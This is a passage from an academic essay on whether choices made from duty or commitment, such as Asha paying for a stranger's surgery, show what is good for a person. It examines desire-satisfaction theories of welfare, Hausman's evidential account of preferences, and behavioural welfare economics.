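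The restrictions also let in too much, which is a more serious problem for the study of commitment. Asha wants *herself* to do what she owes. That desire is about her own life and can't be satisfied unless she exists, so the restrictions count its satisfaction as a benefit to her. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, repeats this objection to Overvold, which others had made before. In an example from Mariqueo-Russell's thesis, a wish not to commit tax fraud is a wish about oneself, yet people cheat on their taxes because honesty costs them money. Overvold's repair therefore works for a father who wants his sons to be educated, but not for one who wants to do his duty by them. Much of what Sen calls commitment resembles the second case, because people who act on principle usually care that they themselves keep the promise or tell the truth.

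Barrett proposes a different restriction, that something is good for me to the extent that I want it *for my own sake*. Philosophers usually describe a desire by who has it, what it is for, and how strong it is. Barrett adds a fourth element, the "target", which is the person for whose sake one has the desire. D(*A*, *x*, *s*, *t*) means that agent *A* desires that *x* be the case, with strength *s*, for the sake of *t*. For example, a father might want his daughter to win an award for her sake, or he might want it just as strongly for his own. The two desires have the same agent, object and strength, and differ only in their target.

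A critic might say that the two fathers ultimately want different things, such as the daughter's happiness in one case and a warm glow of parental success in the other. Barrett replies that desires can have different targets even when people want the same thing as an end in itself. If a friend's child is in danger, you might want the child to be safe for the child's sake, for your friend's, or for nobody's in particular.

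On this view, the father who dies does not benefit from his sons' education if he wanted it for their sake, and you do not benefit from the stranger's cure. Asha wanted to pay either for the stranger's sake or because she owed it, in which case she may have wanted to pay for nobody's sake. Either way, the payment did not satisfy a desire that counts toward her wellbeing. A fan can still benefit from her team's win if she wanted it for her own sake.

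These are the right answers, but the theory may get them by assuming them. Wanting something for my own sake sounds a lot like wanting it because it would be good for me, and if it is the same thing, the theory explains welfare in terms of welfare. Barrett denies that the theory is circular and treats a desire's target as a basic fact about it, like its strength. Even if he is right, that fact can be hard to determine. Many fans, if asked, would not know whether they wanted their team to win for their own sake or for the team's.

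### Adding up satisfaction over a life

Heathwood's 2011 paper keeps every desire, including the father's desire about his sons, but changes how the theory uses them. On the theory that Overvold attacked, the best life for a person is the one they now prefer among the lives they could lead. Heathwood would instead count the desires satisfied and frustrated within each life, weight them by strength, and call the life with the best balance the best. The father's preference at the moment of choice has no special authority because it is only one of the thousands of desires he would have had.

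Heathwood gives no figures, but some invented ones make the theory easier to follow. Suppose the father's desire to send his sons to college has strength 10. By dying he satisfies it and forfeits later satisfactions worth 25. The balances are

shorter life: 10

longer life: 25 − 10 = 15

so the longer life is better for him by 5, and he has made a sacrifice. We can't just compare the 10 with the 25. In the longer life the father also fails to get something he badly wants, and the theory subtracts that frustration. The later satisfactions therefore have to be worth more than 20, not just more than 10, before his death counts as a sacrifice. If his guilt kept coming back and added another 6 of frustration, the longer life would be worth only 9, and dying would have been the better choice for him. Heathwood rules this out by stipulating that the guilt fades and that the satisfactions of a long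 life heavily outweigh it.

The 10 in the shorter life is also open to question, since the first son starts college four years after his father's death. Heathwood counts this as a satisfied desire. If nothing after death can benefit a person, the 10 would become 0 and the sacrifice would be larger.

Heathwood answers the objection that a fully informed person would always prefer the life with more satisfaction, so the father could not have chosen as he did. In his example, an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two lives. In one, she lives in luxury and wants luxury, and everyone else is miserable, but she no longer minds. In the other, she toils and hates it, and everyone else flourishes, but she no longer cares whether they do. She knows the first life would satisfy her future desires far better, but she chooses the second because of what she cares about now.

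This is a good reply to Overvold, and Heathwood has other reasons for the theory. People rank the same possible life differently at different ages, but it makes little sense to say that a whole life was good relative to one's twenties and bad relative to one's fifties. The theory avoids this problem by judging a life by a total, which doesn't depend on the age at which the person ranks it. The theory also counts someone who sets out to cycle without knowing that it will rain as worse off, because of how much they will want to be somewhere else once they are wet. Heathwood therefore doesn't need to ask what the cyclist would have wanted with a better forecast.

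Adding up desires also has a problem, which Parfit illustrated with an imaginary drug. He injects you with it, and from then on you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, the drug has no effects you would notice, and he gives you as much as you need. You satisfy a very strong desire every morning, so your total keeps rising, but it is hard to believe that the drug has made you better off. Van der Deijl and Brouwer have argued more generally that no desire theory handles the gain and loss of desires plausibly, and Barrett has defended adding up desires against their objections.

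### Alice at the soup kitchen

Everyone who proposes one of these repairs agrees that the father would have been better off alive. His case shows that the original theory was wrong, but not which repair is right. Philosophers need borderline cases to choose between the repairs, and people's reactions to those cases are less firm.

Heathwood considers one such case as a new argument from self-sacrifice. Alice badly wants to go to the disco with her friends, but she could volunteer at a soup kitchen instead. She decides that volunteering is right, goes, and stays all evening. The rest of her life will be the same either way, so she loses no later satisfactions. She could leave at any time and doesn't, so she must want to be at the soup kitchen more than at the disco. It seems to follow that she gets more satisfaction there, and that by Heathwood's theory she has sacrificed nothing.

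One could reply that Alice acts on a moral belief rather than a desire, so staying at the soup kitchen satisfies no strong desire of hers. Heathwood would rather not rely on this reply, because it would make the desire theory depend on a disputed claim about motivation. He argues instead that the inference is a fallacy, because it judges how good the disco would have been for Alice by how much she wants it while she is ladling soup. On his theory, that depends on what she would have wanted while at the disco.

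Suppose that at the soup kitchen her desire to be there has strength 8 and her desire to be at the disco has strength 6. At the disco she would have got caught up in the music and the company, so that her desire to be there rose to 9 and her desire to be at the soup kitchen fell to 3. Then

soup kitchen: 8 − 6 = 2

disco: 9 − 3 = 6

and Alice has given up a better evening, although at every moment she preferred to be where she was.

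To rescue the argument, a critic must stipulate that Alice's desires would not have changed in this way. In that case, she would have spent the whole night at the disco wishing fairly strongly that she were at the soup kitchen, and nothing at the disco would have excited her much. Heathwood thinks it then no longer seems obvious that she made a sacrifice. He adds that we can admire Alice without believing that she lost anything.

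That last remark is a useful warning about all these cases. When we hear that someone acted for others, we easily assume that they lost by it, so our sense that Alice made a sacrifice may partly be a response to her motives. But Heathwood's answer has an awkward consequence, which is that people seem to lose less by acting on their principles the more firmly they hold them. Asha's case is much like Alice's, because she gave up one holiday and the rest of her life went on as before. On his answer, whether she made a sacrifice depends on how she would have felt on the beach. She lost a lot by paying if she would have forgotten the stranger by the second day, but she may have lost nothing if she would have spent the fortnight wishing she had paid.

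Heathwood accepts something close to this. On his view, if someone would feel so guilty about refusing to give to charity that they would be worse off, then giving is not literally a sacrifice. Guilt is unpleasant, so this seems right. The conclusion is less clear for someone who would enjoy the holiday while thinking, without much feeling, that she ought to have stayed at home and paid. Both people could be described as wishing they had paid, but they don't seem equally badly off.

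### Being moved by something and being attracted to it

By 2019 Heathwood had a case that he thought was a serious problem for his earlier theory. You and a good friend both badly want the last slice of pizza, but you pretend to be full so that your friend will take it. You crave the slice all evening, but you would not change your decision, because you think it was the right and selfless thing to do. You lose no later satisfactions and never stop preferring what you did, so adding up desires over a life does not help the theory explain why you would have been a little better off with the pizza.

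Heathwood's solution is to distinguish behavioural desire (being disposed to pursue something) from genuine desire (being attracted to it), a distinction Fanciullo later applied to preference. One behavioural desire is stronger than another if you would choose its object over the other's, and one genuine desire is stronger than another if its object appeals to you more. In an example Heathwood borrows from Justin Gosling, Gosling has been working all morning and longs to go for a walk. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who depends on his company, and Gosling goes to visit him with a sinking heart. In one sense Gosling must have wanted to visit, since he did, but in another he can truthfully say that he did not want to at all.

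Heathwood now counts only genuine desires, which are desires for things that appeal to you. The pizza appealed to you and your friend's having it did not, so you acted against your own interest when you let your friend have it. On this view, Parfit's drug also doesn't benefit you if you take each dose without enthusiasm. If you look forward to it and love the effect, Heathwood accepts that you do benefit, much as you would from a new hobby.

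In Overvold's argument, premise 2 is true if "desire" means behavioural desire, and premise 3 is at least plausible if it means genuine desire, but neither meaning makes both premises true. This seems to be the best account of why the argument fails. It also explains why Overvold could easily defend premise 2 by widening the meaning of "want".

On this theory, fulfilling a duty can benefit someone who embraces it gladly. Heathwood says that if we truly care about our ideals, and do not just subscribe to them coolly or grudgingly, it can be worse for us when they are not realised. Giving your friend the slice may have been best for you if you would have enjoyed seeing them eat it, would have felt guilty about taking it, and did not find it very appealing once you had thought about whose turn it was. Similarly, the payment itself benefits Asha if she is delighted to be able to help, but not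 if she pays reluctantly. Even if she is delighted, she could be worse off overall than if she had taken a holiday that appealed to her more.

Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, uses three violinists playing at a party to draw a further distinction that bears on dutiful people. Newbie would be thrilled if the guests listened but expects them not to. Diva takes it for granted that they will listen and would hate to be ignored. Paycheck only wants to be paid. Newbie and Diva both prefer an attentive audience, but having one is very good for Newbie and does little for Diva, while being ignored is very bad for Diva and does little harm to Newbie. Pallies concludes that things are good for us because we are disposed to take pleasure in them, and bad for us because we are disposed to take displeasure in them. A single scale of preference does not distinguish these two dispositions.

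Many conscientious people are like Diva. They take no pleasure in telling the truth, but they would be disgusted with themselves if they lied. On Pallies's account, telling the truth spares them something bad without giving them anything good. People who take pleasure in honesty are more like Newbie. The account is less convincing when applied to Parfit's stranger on the train. It implies that Newbie benefits from an attentive audience even if she never finds out about it, because she is disposed to take pleasure in it. By the same reasoning, anyone who would be pleased to learn of the stranger's cure benefits from it without ever hearing of it, which Parfit expected us to find incredible.

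Mariqueo-Russell has three objections to relying on genuine desire. The first is that people's enthusiasm for the same thing comes and goes, which suggests that there is one kind of desire with two aspects, not two kinds. Heathwood had already said that this distinction matters little, and the objection does not seem to hurt the theory. The second objection is stronger. People who are exhausted or mildly depressed may feel no enthusiasm for their projects, and it would be odd to conclude that the success of those projects makes no difference to them while they are in that state. Heathwood discusses only an extreme case, a perfectly cool being that tries to win at chess but would not mind losing, and says that winning does it no good. Even if that is true of such a being, it may not be true of someone who is exhausted.

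Mariqueo-Russell also objects that people make some sacrifices enthusiastically. A parent who dies to save her children from terrible harm may be eager to do it, and she has still made a sacrifice. But Heathwood can agree that she has, because he adds up satisfactions over a life, and the parent loses all those she would have had later. The objection works only when a person is eager, loses no later satisfactions, and is still worse off, and it is not easy to think of a convincing example.

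### Acting on the weaker desire

Mariqueo-Russell's own solution is to reject premise 2. People don't always do what they most want, even in a sense of "want" that matters for welfare, because desires don't always move us in proportion to their strength.

Imagine spending a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution when you could be lying in the park. The work is dull but important, and while doing it you feel that you are giving up something you want more. On Heathwood's 2011 theory, the loss has to lie in the future, or in what you would have come to want at the park. Mariqueo-Russell thinks this misdescribes the experience, since the loss seems to be happening all day. Suppose your desire for the park has strength 7 and your desire to help the campaign has strength 4, but the second motivates you more. You satisfy the weaker desire and frustrate the stronger one, so you are worse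 off at the time.

The best evidence that a desire's strength can differ from its power to motivate comes from depression rather than self-sacrifice. Mariqueo-Russell quotes a man who badly wanted to be at his son's wedding. He went through electroshock therapy, which he dreaded, to prepare himself, but when the day came he could not get out of bed, and he said that it broke his heart. It would be perverse to deny that he really wanted to go. If a strong desire can lose nearly all its power to motivate, then a weak desire might sometimes have more power than its strength would suggest. Because this is testimony about a real person's life, it supports the psychological claim in a way that the invented example of the leafleter could not.

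The proposal leaves open how to measure the strength of a desire. Strength can't be motivational force, because the proposal allows a weaker desire to move us more. If it is how much the thing appeals to us, then Mariqueo-Russell is closer to Heathwood's 2019 theory than their disagreement suggests. The proposal also explains conscience and procrastination in the same way. The leafleter and the employee who never gets round to joining the pension plan both act on a weaker desire that happened to move them more, even though the leafleter thinks she is doing the right thing and would do it again, while the employee wishes he had signed up.

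If Mariqueo-Russell is right, choices are poor evidence of welfare even for someone who believes that welfare is just getting what one wants. The thought experiment stipulates the volunteer's motive, but a passer-by who takes a leaflet from her cannot tell what it is. She may be there because she most wants to be there, or because her conscience overrode a much stronger wish to be in the park.

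## Preferences as fallible evidence of welfare

Economists could avoid these disputes about desire by treating preferences as evidence of welfare rather than as what welfare consists in, much as a doctor treats a high temperature as evidence of infection. Hausman and McPherson (2009) propose this in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. They deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, because preferences are not always self-interested and can rest on false beliefs. But they argue that when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. This evidential account, as philosophers call it, gives a partial defence of cost-benefit analysts who rely on willingness to pay.

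On a desire-satisfaction theory, the faster train is better for a commuter because she prefers it. On the evidential account, the train is better for her for some other reason, such as the extra hour at home, and her preference is evidence of this. That evidence can mislead, and even a corrected preference is still only evidence of what is better for her. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that satisfying even informed and rational preferences does not constitute wellbeing.

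Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, concludes that policymakers have little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare. But he adds that most economists also recognise the importance of freedom, rights and justice. Any of these could be a reason to let Asha spend her $500 as she thinks right, even if her choice is poor evidence of her welfare.

### The two conditions and Asha's payment

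The evidential account requires that the person's preferences be self-interested and that the person be well informed. Hersch (2015), in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, divides the second condition into true beliefs about the options and competence at judging which is better for oneself. In Hersch's example, a woman has a drink in front of her that contains arsenic. She will leave it alone if she knows it would kill her, can see that dying would be bad for her, and is choosing for her own good. If she has never heard of arsenic, she may drink it by mistake. She may also drink it knowing what it is, because her death is the only way to convince the authorities that millions of people have arsenic in their water. Hersch also gives a milder case, in which a slightly hungry person gives a sandwich to a famished stranger.

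Asha meets the second condition about as well as anyone could, but fails the first because she is not choosing for her own good.

Being well informed does not make up for this, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 90% of people who spend money for their own good end up better off than if they had kept it. Suppose also that when people spend from duty, their choice carries no information about their welfare, so that half of them end up better off. Of 100 people who buy a blender, 90 want it for themselves and 10 feel obliged to replace one they borrowed and broke. Of 100 people who give to a hospital, 20 do it for their own good and 80 from duty. The numbers who end up better off are

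blender: (90 × 0.9) + (10 × 0.5) = 86

hospital: (20 × 0.9) + (80 × 0.5) = 58

If the 20 self-interested donors had perfect judgement, the second figure would rise only to 60. And if the other 80 were all like Asha, who correctly expected that paying would make her worse off, it would fall to 20. When someone with good judgement believes that a choice will reduce their welfare, that belief is evidence that it will.

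### Finding out what someone was aiming at

An analyst who uses the evidential account has to know whether people were choosing for their own good. Hersch thinks that analysts who take no view on what wellbeing is have no standard for assessing this, or whether people judge their own good correctly. The second claim seems right, but the first is too strong, because whether Asha was aiming at her own good is a question about her motives. The analyst can ask her whom she did it for, just as one can find out that a man jogs for his health without having a theory of health.

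The conditions are hard to apply to people whose idea of their own good includes acting well. Suppose Beth also pays for a stranger's surgery, but does so because she thinks a generous life is the best life for her. She meets the first condition because she is aiming at her own good as she sees it. She is a good judge of that good if generosity is one of the objective goods, but not if hedonism is true and she would have enjoyed a holiday more. The analyst therefore has to choose between these theories of welfare to decide whether Beth's payment is evidence of her welfare.

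Fanciullo suggests that choosing from self-interest means choosing on the basis of what genuinely attracts or repels us. If so, people who meet Hausman's conditions satisfy their strongest genuine preference as well as their circumstances allow, which would explain why their choices indicate what is good for them. This gives the self-interest condition a clear meaning, but it is less neutral than Hausman wants, since a hedonist or an objective-list theorist need not agree that people benefit from getting what attracts them. It also doesn't help an analyst who can observe only choices, because Fanciullo denies that choices are evidence of genuine preferences.

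An example in Hausman (2022), *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, suggests that choices alone can never show that the first condition holds. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks poisoned wine. Hausman treats this as a mistake, because she wanted wine and did not know about the poison, but in a footnote he asks whether she might have known and drunk it to protect Hamlet. She was either choosing for herself but badly informed, or well informed but sacrificing herself. A spectator who sees only that she drinks can't tell which, or rule out that the wine is harmless and she is simply enjoying it.

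Watching Asha for longer would show how much she will pay and for whom. But to classify any of those payments as self-interested, the analyst would already need some idea of what a self-interested person in her position would choose. That idea has to come from something other than her choices, such as what she says about her reasons or what people generally find good for them.

### Why a weekly shop is safer evidence than a vote

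Everyday purchases often seem to meet both conditions, even without close investigation. Someone who buys the same coffee every week usually drinks it herself, knows how it tastes, and can switch brands if she stops liking it. Hardly anyone buys coffee out of a sense of obligation to someone else.

Donations are weak evidence of the donor's welfare because the benefit goes mainly to someone else, and the donor may never learn whether the money did any good. Voting is even weaker evidence, because a single vote is so unlikely to change the result that voters can expect almost no personal gain from it. Many people vote because they think they should, and some vote for a party that will raise their taxes. A man who leaves his job to look after his mother may act out of love, obligation and the knowledge that nobody else will do it, and we cannot tell these motives apart from the hours he spends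 caring for her.

Environmental valuation combines several of these problems. Economists sometimes ask people how much they would pay to protect a place such as a remote forest. Someone who never intends to go there may answer $40 because she thinks destroying it would be wrong. An analyst who counts the $40 as a benefit to her makes the same error as one who credits Asha with $500. The second condition is also less likely to hold than it is for coffee, since most people have never paid to protect a forest before and can't learn from having chosen badly.

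The type of transaction is only a rough guide to motive. Hausman mentions Maryanne, a longtime vegetarian who is unlikely to order steak instead of stuffed squash. Her order is good evidence of what is better for her if she avoids meat because it makes her feel ill. But if she would love the steak and avoids it because she thinks killing animals is wrong, she acts from commitment whenever she eats out.

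### Are self-interested preferences reliable?

The fact that a preference is plainly self-interested does not show that it is good evidence of wellbeing. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that Hausman and McPherson still need to show that self-interested preferences are sufficiently reliable evidence of wellbeing, or that they are in some other sense the best evidence we have. These standards differ because the best available evidence can still be too unreliable to use, as with a weather forecast for a day six months away.

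The second condition requires people to be good judges, but this does not establish whose preferences are reliable. If a "good judge" is someone who is usually right about what is good for them, the account is true by definition, and the analyst must then find out who the good judges are. If the term means something easier to check, such as a sober adult who knows the relevant facts, the account makes an empirical claim that such people usually prefer what is better for them. Testing that claim would require comparing their preferences with some other measure of their welfare, which would also need a defence.

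Sarch argues that the defence is unfinished, which leaves open whether someone can finish it. Early thermometer makers were in a similar position because they had no settled theory of heat. They checked their instruments against one another and against things they were already fairly sure about, such as the boiling of water. Hausman thinks economists have similar checks available.

### Common-sense beliefs about what is good for people

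Hausman concedes that economists need some notion of what is good for people before they can treat preferences as evidence of it. According to Hersch, Hausman thinks platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. People with very different philosophical views accept these platitudes, and economists can use them to judge when the conditions for treating preferences as evidence hold.

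Hersch asks why economists should study choices at all if they can already tell what is good for people. The most charitable answer, Hersch suggests, is that platitudes cover the obvious cases and show in which kinds of situation people choose well for themselves. Economists can then trust choices in similar situations that no platitude covers, such as whether school uniforms should be made of cotton or polyester. This seems reasonable if people's motives are also similar. But parents who choose fabrics for comfort may choose differently once they hear how cotton pickers live, and an economist who still treats their choices as evidence about comfort will be wrong.

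Hausman's 2022 paper on nudges gives common sense a larger role. A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any or changing their costs much. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Hausman objects that people often form their preferences on the spot. Nancy might judge option X better for her if nudged towards X, and Y better if nudged towards Y, so her approval does not show which option is better for her.

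Hausman's alternative is to rely on "prudential rules of thumb". His friend Mary, a borderline diabetic, eats two helpings of chocolate mousse and regrets it the next morning. We can call this a mistake without knowing which of her conflicting preferences is her true one, because fruit is healthier than mousse, it is good to be healthier, and mousse has no other generally important benefit over fruit. Hausman admits that such rules have exceptions and avoid all the hard questions about what wellbeing is. He thinks they are a questionable basis for coercion, but a good enough reason for a cafeteria to put the fruit where people will see it.

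A rule of thumb could also help with Asha. People generally do better with a holiday than without one, and Asha herself thinks she lost by paying. But Mary's mousse and Asha's payment both conflict with such rules, which do not distinguish weakness of will from conscience. A bank that cared only about its customers' welfare might put the holiday fund at the top of its app and hide the donation button three menus down. This might well leave people like Asha better off, but it would treat her sense of duty as a lapse of self-control. Hausman's main examples are about diet and pensions, where conscience is less likely to be mistaken for weakness of will.

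He does say that economists can sensibly speak of "cleaning up" preferences that are not entirely self-interested. In Asha's case, they would ignore what she thinks she owes and keep only her judgment of which option is better for her. They would have to learn that judgment from her, not from her payment.

### When choices and other measures disagree

Hersch's main objection is that common sense supports other measures of wellbeing just as well as it supports choices. Most of us think that people can usually tell how their own lives are going, so answers to life-satisfaction surveys also count as evidence. These answers are fallible too. In one experiment, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported being much happier with their lives as a whole. Common sense is enough to discount those answers, since everyone knows that a dime hardly affects how well a life is going. But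 often we have no common-sense reason to discount either the survey answers or the choices, and the two may still disagree. We would then need a theory of wellbeing to decide which is the better measure, and Hausman wants to do without such a theory.

One of Hersch's two examples is the economist Richard Easterlin's finding that income and happiness go together within a country, but much less clearly, if at all, across countries or over time. Other economists dispute this finding, but if it is right, policymakers who go by GDP per head will value growth more than those who go by reported satisfaction. The example is not ideal, because GDP per head measures income and is at best a distant proxy for what people choose.

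The other example is a study of colonoscopy patients by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman. Patients' later ratings of the procedure had almost no correlation with its length (0.03). They correlated much more strongly (0.67) with the average of the pain at its worst moment and the pain over the last three minutes. Patients may therefore prefer a longer procedure that ends with milder pain, even though it involves more pain in total. A measure that adds up pain moment by moment would favour the shorter procedure.

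Hausman could reply that a patient who prefers the longer procedure because she misremembers how much it hurt is not well informed, so her preference fails the second condition. The objection is more convincing when people know what they are choosing. Someone may take a demanding job believing that she will enjoy her days less but have a better life. We would conclude that she is better off taking the job if we relied on her choice, but worse off if we relied on a record of her moods. It is a platitude that enjoyment and achievement are both good for people, but we can't use platitudes to work out how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

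Hersch sees three options for policymakers: commit to a theory of wellbeing, choose a measure for practical reasons, or stop trying to promote wellbeing. None is very appealing. The problem is less serious when we know that a choice was made from commitment. Hersch agrees that policymakers should drop a measure when its assumptions clearly fail and those behind another hold. On the evidential account, an analyst who knows why Asha paid should disregard the $500 as a measure of her benefit and look for other evidence.

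### Going back to informed preferences

A critic could take these difficulties as a reason to return to the view that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. In *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, Fumagalli argues that economists are justified in relying on a version of that view. He accepts that the evidential account works where its conditions hold, but notes that Hausman himself admits they often don't. When analysts can't tell whether the conditions hold, it is hard to see what they should rely on. General remarks about the value of health and happiness help little where theories of welfare disagree.

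Fumagalli's own view also requires preferences to rest on accurate, though not complete, information and to be reasonably consistent. He defends these requirements by arguing that people who lack information often fail to achieve their own goals, and that people with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose a man prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If he starts with A, he will pay a little to swap it for C, a little more to swap C for B, and more again to swap B for A, which leaves him with A again and less money.

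This is a good reason to want one's preferences to be informed and consistent. But Asha's preferences already are, and she was not aiming at her own welfare.

Fumagalli notes that philosophers dispute cases where people prefer things that seem unrelated to their own welfare, or prefer to sacrifice it. He doesn't try to resolve these cases, but points out that many others are undisputed, that rival theories also have disputed cases, and that people who accept his view can consistently disagree about these. These points are true, but they don't answer Overvold's argument, which requires only one person who knowingly and rationally prefers to be worse off. They would be sufficient if Fumagalli were defending a rule of evidence, which can have exceptions, but he is defending a claim about what welfare is.

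Defenders of informed preferences could exclude Asha's preference with a restriction like Barrett's, which counts only what people want for their own sake. They would then have to identify those preferences, which is much the same task that the evidential account's first condition requires.

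## What formal models can recover from choices alone

Fumagalli requires preferences to be reasonably consistent, but people's choices often aren't. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which students put a price on a coffee mug. Students who already had the mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while those choosing between the mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Everyone could go home with either the mug or money, so the gap looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which price is wrong.

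Behavioural welfare economists try to judge welfare when people's choices conflict or rest on mistakes. Some rely only on the choices that don't conflict. Others look for a consistent set of preferences underneath the errors. They devised both methods for people who choose badly, unlike Asha, who chooses carefully.

### The unambiguous choice criterion

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that an analyst should count option *x* as better for a person than option *y* if *x* is unambiguously chosen over *y*, meaning that the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If the person sometimes chooses each option when the other is available, the analyst should leave the two unranked.

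The rule applies across every menu that contains both options and every way of presenting the same menu. Bernheim and Rangel use "ancillary condition" to mean a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant, such as which option is labeled "status quo". Suppose one student had given both prices for the mug, depending on how the experimenter put the question. She would always take the mug over $3 and $8 over the mug, so the analyst can rank the mug between the two amounts. At $5 her answers conflict, so the analyst draws no conclusion.

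Bernheim and Rangel also give an abstract example with three options, which could be dishes at lunch. A man makes these choices:

| Menu | His choice |
|---|---|
| Soup, pasta | Soup |
| Pasta, curry | Pasta |
| Soup, curry | Curry |
| Soup, pasta, curry | Soup |

Suppose a diner picks soup over pasta, pasta over curry, and curry over soup, but picks soup when all three are available. No ordinary ranking fits these choices. But he never picks pasta when he could have soup, so soup is better for him than pasta. He never picks curry when he could have pasta, so pasta is better for him than curry. Soup and curry stay unranked because his choice between them depends on whether pasta is also available. A planner who has to replace his pasta can safely give him soup, but has no basis for replacing soup with curry or curry with soup.

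As long as he chooses something from every menu, the rule cannot rank the dishes in a circle, with soup above pasta, pasta above curry and curry above soup. If all three rankings held, he could not choose anything from the full menu, because each is a dish he never takes when one particular other dish is available. A planner who follows the rule is therefore safe from the kind of exploitation that Fumagalli worries about. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule ranks more pairs of options without sometimes overruling what a person chose.

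### Someone who always gives

Suppose Asha decides every year whether to pay for a stranger's surgery or spend the money on herself. Sometimes she could buy a holiday instead, sometimes a new sofa, and sometimes either. She pays for the surgery every time, so paying is unambiguously chosen over keeping the money. The analyst concludes that paying is better for her, even though Asha thinks she would have been better off with the holiday.

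The rule gives the clearest answer about people who follow their principles most consistently. Carl feels the same duty as Asha, but he pays only when the hospital telephones, not when it writes. If the analyst treats the telephone call as an ancillary condition, Carl's choices conflict and the analyst draws no conclusion about him. Asha would pay either way, so the analyst is certain that she benefits.

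Bernheim and Rangel let analysts discard some choices before applying the rule, such as those a person made while confused, but Asha was not confused. An analyst could instead discard choices made from duty, and Sunstein (2020) proposes something close to this in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*. He thinks regulators should presume in favour of people's choices only when these are self-regarding, well informed and reasonably free of bias. But a list of Asha's choices does not show which were self-regarding, which is the same problem that Hausman's first condition faces. If the analyst discards every occasion on which Asha could have given, just to be safe, there are no choices between giving and keeping left to learn from.

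### Defining welfare by choice

Bernheim and Rangel can reply that their rule was never meant to detect how well someone's life is going. Economists can defer to choices because choices reveal a person's true aims, or they can define welfare in terms of choice and leave those aims out of it. Bernheim and Rangel do the latter, suggesting that choices are a proper guide "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else".

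On this definition, "paying is better for Asha" just means she never keeps the money when she could pay. That claim is true, and her lost holiday is no evidence against it. But a minister who hears that a policy raises people's welfare will assume it does them some good, when the analyst has shown only that it gives them what they would have chosen.

The definition also makes Asha's own view self-contradictory. She thinks she knowingly and consistently chose what was worse for her, which is impossible if welfare is whatever she consistently chooses. Yet anyone who hears her say it understands what she means.

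By 2016 Bernheim had changed his mind about some of this. He defended the rule on the premise that people seek to benefit themselves when they choose, and he used the rule to draw conclusions about their wellbeing. So he can no longer give the earlier reply to the objection that Asha was not seeking to benefit herself. He accepts that economists' notion of welfare may fall short of a philosophical ideal, but thinks this shouldn't worry them much if the notion captures important aspects of wellbeing and is practical to use. Sunstein calls that reasonable but thinks the shortfall could be a fatal flaw in some cases.

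Bernheim's view that analysts should defer to people's direct judgements, such as Norma's about fruit, doesn't help here. Sunstein doubts that her preference for apples over pears is a direct judgement, since apples are hardly anyone's ultimate objective. Doing what one owes to a stranger is a much more plausible ultimate objective, so an analyst who defers to direct judgements has more reason to defer to Asha's choice to pay than to Norma's choice of fruit.

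### Looking for true preferences underneath the errors

Many behavioural economists, including Beshears and colleagues, try to resolve conflicts by looking for the preferences a person would act on if they made no errors. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification".

Formal models can sometimes infer what people want even from choices based on mistaken beliefs. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, imagine a woman who has just seen a coin land heads three times. She turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three tails, she bets on heads in the same way. She evidently believes that a run of one side makes the other more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy. When the prizes are fruit, again after three heads, she turns down five oranges on heads and five apples on tails,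 and takes four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. She has accepted less fruit to have the oranges on the side she expects, so she must like oranges more than apples, even though her bet did not improve her real chance of getting them.

Purification can even overrule someone who never contradicts himself. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, describe a drinker who gets 1 unit of utility from alcohol and loses 2 from being inebriated. He treats his state of mind as fixed when he decides. If he is going to be sober anyway, a drink gives him 1 instead of 0, and if he is going to be drunk anyway, it gives him −1 instead of −2. So he always drinks, and ends up with

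1 − 2 = −1

when he could have had 0 by staying sober. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, drinking is better for him, because he never turns it down. Dalton and Ghosal call it a mistake, because he has ignored an effect of his own action on himself.

To say that Asha lost by paying, an analyst also needs grounds for overruling consistent choices, and Dalton and Ghosal's model supplies none in her case. They equate utility with welfare, so anyone in the model who takes account of all the consequences does what is best for themselves. Asha took account of all the consequences and still chose what was worse for her. An analyst using the model would have to conclude, wrongly, that she either gained by paying or overlooked something.

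Infante and colleagues object to the whole search for true preferences. They think it assumes an "inner rational agent", with perfectly consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. To see whether such preferences exist, they imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also has unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, his choice could still depend on where the cake was, because he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever catches his eye. Joe may then have no true preference between cake and fruit.

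This criticism is persuasive for cake and fruit, but less so for the woman betting on coins, who simply has a false belief. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden themselves accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. They originally counted Hausman among the supporters of purification, but acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that he does not fully endorse it. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It bases purification on structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on the quality of the person's reasoning process.

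Whoever is right about Joe, purification doesn't remove Asha's payment, because it wasn't an error. Purification can even make the evidence about her welfare worse. If she were too tired one year to act on her principles and took the holiday, that choice would be good evidence about her welfare, but an economist who corrects for weak will would replace it with the payment she would otherwise have made.

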